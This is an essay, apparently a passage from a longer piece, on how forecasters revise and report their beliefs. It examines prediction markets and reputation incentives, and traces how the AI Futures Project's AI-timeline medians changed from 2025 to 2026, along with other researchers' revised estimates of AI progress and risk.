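A market lets Bob act on a change of mind without announcing it. Suppose that in January he pays 70 cents for a contract worth $1 if there is a recession. By February he thinks the contract is worth 50 cents, and the market price is 65 cents. Holding on to look consistent would then cost him 15 cents by his own estimate, because he could sell the contract for that much more than he thinks it is worth.

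Mowshowitz thought this privacy was a key part of why markets work. Even someone who sees Bob sell can't be sure why, since he might be reducing a risk or betting on a short-term price move. Mowshowitz suggested that holding traders accountable only for their profits and losses might draw out more information.

The drawback is that listeners get a price instead of Bob's own forecast or reasons. He could sell his contracts and keep saying 70% in public if he values his reputation more than his trading profits. Markets also need enough traders. Gelman and colleagues note that election betting markets can overreact to polls or reinforce their own mistakes. During the 2020 campaign, the markets gave Joe Biden a 50–60% chance while poll-based models gave him 70–90%, and the gap alone could not show which was wrong.

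### Publishing the reasoning

Another commenter, who worked with the forecasting groups Good Judgment and Metaculus, thought the best remedy was to expect forecasters to explain their reasoning. People would then credit Bob for his reasoning as well as his accuracy, and he would have to say why he disagreed with the evidence behind Alice's forecast. If one new statistic had moved him from 75% to 50%, he would find it easier to cite the statistic than to invent an excuse for stopping at 70%.

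This addresses the weakness in Falk and Zimmermann's first experiment as a guide to real forecasts. An explanation lets listeners see whether the facts changed or Bob made a mistake. Falk and Zimmermann remark that politicians work hard to explain their changes of mind for much the same reason.

Mowshowitz agreed that explanations were part of the solution, but called them "toxic" in the world his post describes. Each reason Bob gives is one more thing people can blame him for. He thought people in cooperative groups gladly give credit for thinking that is mostly right. Elsewhere, he recommended giving no credit to those who don't explain, and even marking down pundits who can't show that they are more accurate than the crowd. Mowshowitz considered it a benefit that this would encourage Bob to keep quiet unless he had something useful to add, though when Bob kept quiet, listeners who wanted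 his probability wouldn't get it.

### Dismissal for lying

The threat that Mowshowitz's former employer relied on works only if someone can prove a lie. An example from Gelman and colleagues shows how easily a forecaster could disguise a lie as a technical choice. Suppose a model predicts that Biden will get 54% of the two-party vote, and he needs 51.7% to win the election. If the standard deviation of the forecast is 2 percentage points, his chance of winning is 87.5%. Raising the standard deviation to 3 points lowers his chance by about 10 points. A forecaster who wanted a less embarrassing number could choose the larger standard deviation and defend it as prudent. An employer might find proof in private messages or trades that contradicted the published forecast, but the public seldom sees either.

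Fear of dismissal may also make people say less, and silence can be attractive even without that fear. In Smirnov and Starkov's model, a forecaster is either an expert, who may learn the answer at some point, or a quack, who never does. Each can make one prediction or none. Experts will speak as soon as they know the answer only if a correct early prediction earns them more respect than a correct late one. But then every quack would guess early, unless speaking early immediately hurt their reputation. So any prediction lowers a forecaster's reputation until the outcome is known, while the reputation of those who stay silent gradually rises.

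Forecasters in the model speak only if the chance of a large gain in reputation tempts them enough, and a threat of dismissal would make that gamble less tempting. The model allows only one prediction, so it doesn't cover revisions. Someone like Bob, who has already given a number, can do the equivalent of staying silent by leaving it unchanged, as Christiano feared. An employer can counter this by requiring a new number and an explanation every month, but listeners can't require that of an independent commentator.

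## Revised estimates of AI timelines and risk

Many people who forecast the future of AI are independent commentators, and audiences have little to judge them by because their questions can take years to resolve. Bob's recession forecast will be settled by the end of the summer, but a forecast made in 2026 that AI will probably match the best human experts by 2035 may not be settled for nine years.

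Estimates of risk are even harder to check. Suppose one person gives a 5% chance of a catastrophe from AI by 2070 and another gives 10%. A bad enough catastrophe would leave nobody to judge the forecasts, and if none happens by then, the outcome favours the lower estimate by only 19 to 18 (95% against 90%). Until then, people can see how the stated estimates change, so a forecaster's reputation depends largely on those changes.

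An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Forecasters usually give it as a median, the date by which they think AI has a 50% chance of reaching that level, and the expected-value rule for probabilities doesn't apply to medians. Suppose a forecaster thinks that AI has a 20% chance of reaching the level in any year, if it has not done so already. The median is then always about 3.1 years away, so each year without the event moves the median date a year later, even though the forecaster has made no mistake. Testing this forecaster for slow updating would require following a fixed question, such as the chance of arrival by the end of 2030.

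### What *AI 2027* disclosed

The AI Futures Project is a small research group whose members include Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research and surpasses human experts during 2027. Its January 2026 post, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, lists Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median forecasts going back to 2018, usually with a quotation or a reason, which makes their changes of mind easier to check than most forecasters'.

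The group forecasts several milestones, and anyone who mixes them up will misjudge how far its forecasts have moved. An "automated coder" is AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A "superhuman AI researcher" is AI good enough that the company would rather rely on it alone for research than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The group defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

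Kokotajlo's median for AGI had been 2027 since late 2022. In February 2025, two months before the scenario came out, he wrote that it had moved to 2028. He later explained that the team had considered shifting the whole story by a year, but decided that rewriting it would take too long and would barely change the implications. The first footnote on the scenario's front page said that the story showed something like the authors' mode, the single most likely date, and that their median was "somewhat longer" than the story depicted, but it did not mention 2028.

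Some readers objected, and one asked whether the group had honestly thought the timeline was that short or had chosen the date to frighten people. Kokotajlo answered that he had honestly thought so, and pointed to the footnote and to interviews in which he had given his slightly longer forecast. Unlike Bob, he had therefore stated his real median in public before the scenario appeared. But many more people see a title than read a footnote. Even Mowshowitz once wrote that Kokotajlo had moved to 2028 because of events after publication, and Kokotajlo corrected him. The AI Futures Project conceded in January 2026 that it had not reported its old medians "very prominently".

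Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, that he and his coauthors had tried to depict what they thought most likely on the large questions, though one could debate whether that meant the median or the mode for timelines. A reader had pointed out that a story built by repeatedly asking what is most likely to happen next will tend to finish too early. For example, suppose a project has five steps, each with a 60% chance of taking three months and a 40% chance of taking twelve. A writer who picks the likelier outcome at every step will end the story after 15 months, but the chance of five quick steps is only about 8%, and the most likely total is 33 months.

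### Longer forecasts, then shorter ones

The group's forecasts moved later over the rest of 2025. In August, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was the end of 2029. By November it was about 2030, and by January 2026 it was December 2030. Between April and November, Lifland's median moved from 2031 to 2035. The group released a new forecasting model in December, and newspapers covered it. *The Guardian*'s headline said that a leading expert had delayed the timeline for AI's "possible destruction of humanity".

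Several articles compared the group's old most likely date with a new median, which made the change look bigger than it was. Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two and a half years since April 2025, from 2028 to the end of 2030. The group wrote to each publication's contact address, and the only one that replied denied any error. This is roughly the treatment Bob fears. The group responded by publishing more of its record, but one reader of *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* instead wanted an account of which facts or ideas the forecasters now saw differently.

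Three months later the dates began to move earlier, for reasons explained in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures the length of coding tasks AI can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the doubling time for this length from 5.5 months to four. He also lowered his estimate of the task length an automated coder would need to handle, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. In a simple extrapolation with a four-month doubling time, the second change alone would bring the date forward by about six months.

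| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| Before the April 2026 update | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

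In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines "haven't changed much" and had become slightly shorter. Brendan Halstead, publishing a forecast for the first time, put his median for an automated coder at January 2029. "Slightly" understates Kokotajlo's change. His median was now more than half a year earlier, and the time left until it had fallen from over two years to 15 months. The chart gave the exact months, but a reader who saw only the summary might have been misled.

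The same update changed what the forecasts meant. The authors had never settled whether they were predicting what would actually happen or what would happen if companies went as fast as they could. From August, their forecasts assumed that companies would go as fast as they could. Some authors had assumed this all along, so it is hard to say how much of anyone's shift the change explains.

The largest change came on November 10. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. All the authors now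 expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

One of their methods is an example of an explicit update. Their model simulates many possible futures, and they kept only those in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. Among these, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Requiring a 1.2-fold speed-up in May as well gave a later date, because it implied slower growth. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. The authors published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, but thought these were very unlikely to overturn the main conclusion.

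### Shading, slowness or news?

A forecaster who shades as Bob does takes small steps in one direction. Kokotajlo moved his AGI median later four times in a row between February 2025 and January 2026. A listener who thought he was shading would have expected still later dates, but in April he moved it earlier. Passing time may explain some of the four moves, as in the example of the constant 20% chance, but they added about three and a half years to his median in roughly twelve months.

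Lifland's change in November is even harder to reconcile with Bob's strategy. In August he gave a 10% chance of an automated coder by June 2027, with a median of January 2030. Three months later he expected a superhuman AI researcher, a more demanding milestone, in 2027. Someone protecting the August forecast would have said 2029 in November and waited before moving further.

The three successive shortenings in 2026 are more ambiguous. If a forecaster's changes are equally likely to go either way, three in a row will share a direction one time in four, so the pattern alone proves little. Each shortening also followed new evidence that the group described. But the forecasters may have been updating too slowly on the evidence. In a footnote to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the authors say they may have been "subconsciously biased" towards their existing views when choosing the model's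 inputs. They tried to avoid this by choosing the inputs before seeing the results, though Lifland had seen results from a simplified version.

The same question applies to Lifland's older record. His AGI median fell five times in a row, from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025. He attributes one of the early falls to having badly underestimated progress on two AI benchmarks. He had also been discounting short timelines because he thought people interested in AI safety were biased towards them. He writes that he has forgotten why his median changed in mid-2024, but that the change came at least partly from spending time around people with shorter timelines. He may have learned from them or merely conformed, but a forecaster managing appearances would be unlikely to volunteer that explanation.

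### Changes of mind in November 2026

METR's report also affected people outside the group. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that earlier in the year he would probably have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now thought that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was at most a couple of years away, and possibly a couple of months. He expected AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. Patel said he would not have believed this a couple of months earlier. His reasons included METR's findings, AI's rapid progress in mathematics and Anthropic's report that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

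Christiano, whose essay on sluggish updating had prompted Mowshowitz's post, gave his own estimates in *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026). He saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow. He put the risk of an AI takeover in the same year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. He said that a risk that had been hypothetical was now severe within the next 6–12 months.

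Mowshowitz (2026) thought these changes went in the right direction but came late. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he wrote that many of them felt like "people fixing their failure to update previously". He asked what people had expected METR to report from inside Anthropic, given what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their own pace. He also worried that some people were now overreacting, and put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

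Mowshowitz complains that people were slow to change their beliefs. He does not suggest that anyone concealed a shorter timeline. He included himself in the criticism, writing two days later in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that "even those of us expecting fast were wrong" (Mowshowitz, 2026).

The AI Futures Project's August model allows a partial test of the complaint. If METR's finding was predictable, the group should have had little to update on in November. But the group had given a finding of that size a probability of under 4%, so a large update was the correct response. Mowshowitz may still be right that the finding should not have surprised anyone. In that case, the mistake was in the August forecast, and the November update corrected it.

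In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median for full automation was 2040.

### Who had been too slow

Outcomes give some support to Mowshowitz's charge that forecasters update late. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, but someone who assumed that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have forecast well.

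Some forecasts greatly underestimated AI progress. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI published an AI solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Todd had given a 7% chance that AI would solve such a problem by December 2027. He had also predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026. It reached 40% a year early and 94% by September 2026. Forecasts that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment were accurate.

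Todd explains that AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend would last. His forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one because he thought either could turn out to be right. To an observer, this looks the same as Bob's habit of mixing an old report with a new belief. By the end of 2025 Todd had moved to the faster trend, and his forecasts improved.

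These results show that people's forecasts were too low, which is not quite the same as showing that their updates were too small. The measures also rose together for related reasons, so ten misses are much weaker evidence than ten independent misses. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* considers a set of forecasts that were too high and advises forecasters as a whole not to update much on that result.

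Epoch AI also points out that a person can expect benchmark scores to climb quickly and still have a long timeline, because they think benchmarks are a poor measure of progress towards human-level AI. It calls this a crucial difference between Lifland and Mechanize, a company that Erdil co-founded. Someone who holds that view can honestly move their AGI date only a little even if AI beats every benchmark forecast.

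### Open Philanthropy's estimates

Changes in risk estimates are less well documented than changes in timelines. When a reader asked under the January post how the authors' probability of catastrophe had changed, one of them replied, without stating a number, that they gave it less attention and that bad news about governance and good news about technical safety had roughly cancelled out.

Two researchers at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy published early estimates that people still argue about. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report put the median date for transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) at around 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040. Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report gave roughly a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, and a year later he raised this to more than 10%.

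A commenter on Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, suggested that social pressure had shaped both original estimates. Both researchers later revised their estimates in the same direction as the general mood. Cotra had attributed her update largely to "thinking about things more and talking about them with people", rather than to events in the world. The commenter saw no clear reason why more thought should have led her where opinion was already going. The commenter described this as "motivated cognition that most people are doing most of the time" and denied accusing either researcher of deliberate deceit.

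The charge is about what Cotra and Carlsmith believed. Their forecasts moved with the crowd's, but that does not show that either privately held a different estimate.

It is also weak evidence of motivated thinking. Cotra's explanation describes an ordinary way to update, since a new argument can justify changing a probability just as a new fact can. The public mood and her reasoning may have shifted together because the same arguments influenced both. Errors can also have more mundane causes. A remark in the same blog's discussion was that misjudging one parameter "can ruin the whole project". Kokotajlo's April change gives some idea of how this happens, since revising one input moved his estimate by about six months.

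The commenter has a point about conversation. When forecasters learn from one another, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Lifland thinks Cotra's update may have contributed to his own move to 2038, and in August 2026 Kokotajlo chose a slower rate of progress partly out of deference to Lifland and another researcher. Such deference is sensible if the other person knows something relevant, but it also spreads any bias that person has, possibly without either of them noticing.

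In his 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk*, Carlsmith observed that people often become much more worried when they see a powerful new AI system, even if they had expected such systems to arrive. He advised readers to imagine seeing advanced AI up close, ask how worried they would be then, and worry accordingly now.

Under the expected-value rule, someone at 5% who updates correctly has at most a one-in-ten chance of ever reaching 50%, because a larger chance would by itself put the average of their possible future estimates above 5%. If someone says 5% but thinks it quite likely that they will say 50% once the machines arrive, their estimate is already too low. Carlsmith's change was much smaller. Someone at 5% can have up to an even chance of reaching 10% at some point, so a single doubling is no sign that the first number was insincere or careless.
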